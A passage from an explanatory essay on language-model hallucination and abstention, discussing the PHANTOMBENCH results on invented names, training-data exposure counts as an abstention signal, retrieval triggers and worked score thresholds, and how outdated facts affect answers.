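Models are much worse at abstaining when a question assumes something false. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created more than 60,000 names of nonexistent things, such as the "Battle for Wagner" and "entermolecule chemistry", by recombining parts of real names. They searched for each name in Dolma, the corpus used to train OLMo, and kept only those with no exact match. They tested 21 models, all from 2025 or earlier, and counted any response other than abstention as a hallucination.

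Six widely used open models failed to abstain on an average of 16.2% of questions about whether an invented thing existed, and 33.4% of questions about what its name meant. Overall rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, had the same weakness. On a sample of invented technical terms, it went wrong on 3% of the questions about existence and 35% of those about meaning. Larger models were not always more likely to abstain. When asked where invented events and other named things were located, Qwen3-14B failed to abstain 16% of the time and Qwen3-32B 43%.

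Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things, some rare (at most 15 matches in Dolma) and some common (at least 500). They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset. The rate for invented names correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare names and at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. This suggests that models respond to rarely seen names much as they do to names they have never seen. But the correlations compare average rates, so they don't show that a model can distinguish individual rare names from common ones. The models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on common ones.

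For these questions, a search of the training data could give a clearer signal than confidence. A rule to abstain whenever the name has no match would be right for every invented name in the benchmark, but that follows from how Jung and Gonen selected the names, so it doesn't test the rule. A proper test would also measure how many real names the rule rejects because the corpus spells them differently. Dolma is the training corpus only for OLMo, so a name missing from it might still have appeared in another model's data.

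A model can also abstain and still say something false in the same response. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which a model had abstained, and 11 contained false information about something related.

### What counts could still contribute

Developers could use counts to choose examples for teaching a model to abstain. When the right answers are available, counts add little, because developers can measure recall directly by asking the model each question several times and marking its answers. Counts could even do harm, because a model trained to abstain below the Russian threshold would learn to withhold 95% of the facts it could recall in Russian. Counts are more useful when there is no answer key, since a name that never appears in the training data can still serve as an example for "I don't know."

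Counts could also help developers choose facts for post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which training a finished model on new information first reduced false answers and later increased them. Developers could identify facts that hardly appeared in pretraining and leave them out of the example conversations, to avoid teaching the model to state things it has not learned.

Counts could also help check confident answers. In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence, and 80 of them are right. For half of the answers, the training data contains documents that link the subject to the answer, and 46 of those 50 are right. For the other half it contains none, and only 34 are right. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, giving all 100 answers scores 20, while giving only the first 50 scores 34. Counts can therefore improve decisions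 even when confidence is accurate on average. However, the small gains that Zhang and colleagues found on trivia suggest that the real benefit may be much smaller.

Exposure counts may be most useful for forecasting a model's weak areas before training, when the planned corpus is available but there is no confidence signal. A developer could count how often each drug interaction appears in the corpus, for example, and apply a recall curve from a smaller model trained on a similar mix of text. With Lu and Zhang's curve, the model would recall about 20% of the interactions that appear 10 times and 80% of those that appear 100 times. The developer could then add restatements of the rare ones or plan for the model to look them up. These forecasts are for groups of facts, and counts predict recall much better for groups than for single facts. The developer could also calculate the share of facts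 that appear only once, which gives a rough lower limit on errors for facts without a pattern.

### Looking up the answer instead

A model with access to documents can search for an answer instead of abstaining. In 2022, Mallen and colleagues proposed that a model answer from its weights when the subject of the question is popular and retrieve documents when it is not.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, built a more elaborate trigger for retrieval. It scores each question by combining the frequency of its words, the gap between the model's confidence and the quality of its answer, and how unusual an update the question would cause in training. Retrieving documents only for high-scoring questions made six existing systems two to seven times as fast on Google-search and trivia questions. It also improved their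 answers by 0.1 to 2 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap.

Word frequency contributed very little to the overlap score on the Google-search questions. Leaving it out lowered the score from 43.7 to 43.5, while leaving out the training-update term lowered it to 41.6. The published formula also compares the model's answer with the correct one, which isn't available when a user asks a new question, so it is unclear how the trigger would work in practice.

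The option to search changes the threshold for answering from memory. Suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points, that a search leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and that the delay costs the equivalent of 0.1 points. Searching then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1, or 0.7. Answering from memory is better only if

p − 3(1 − p) > 0.7

which means that p must be above 92.5% instead of 75%. On Lu and Zhang's curve, the minimum number of exposures would rise from 79 to about 250. The cheaper and more reliable the search, the fewer facts are worth answering from memory.

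A system that can search its training data quickly enough to count the documents about a fact can usually read some of them too, which makes counting a less attractive way to decide whether to answer each question. Jung and Gonen note that popular chat products now often search the web before answering, which in many cases helps them abstain on invented names. A trigger based on counts would matter most where search is slow, expensive or forbidden, for instance when medical questions must stay private. The developer could then compute the counts in advance and store them with the model.

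### Secret data, unmatched questions and outdated facts

Outsiders cannot count exposures for most leading models, because the training data is secret. But developers have the data and could publish counts for important subjects without releasing the text.

Even with the data, someone has to match each question to a fact. Users paraphrase, misspell names, and ask questions that depend on several facts at once. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 44% of the five-token runs in the Google-search questions were absent from the 1.3-trillion-token corpus. Many of the missing runs were ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him". An exact search would therefore treat many familiar facts as new.

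A high count can also mislead when a fact has changed since training. If a country replaced its prime minister last month, the old name may have thousands of exposures and the new one none. The count correctly predicts that the model will produce the old name, but that answer is now wrong. The model's confidence has the same problem because it reflects the same text.

A forecast can allow for this by multiplying the chance of recall by the chance that the fact still holds. Suppose a model's training data ended two years ago, the model has a 95% chance of recalling who was prime minister then, and the prime minister has a 15% chance of changing each year. The chance that the model's answer is right today is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 69%. If the threshold for answering is 75%, the model should abstain or search. More exposures would not change that decision, because even perfect recall would raise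 the chance only to 72%.
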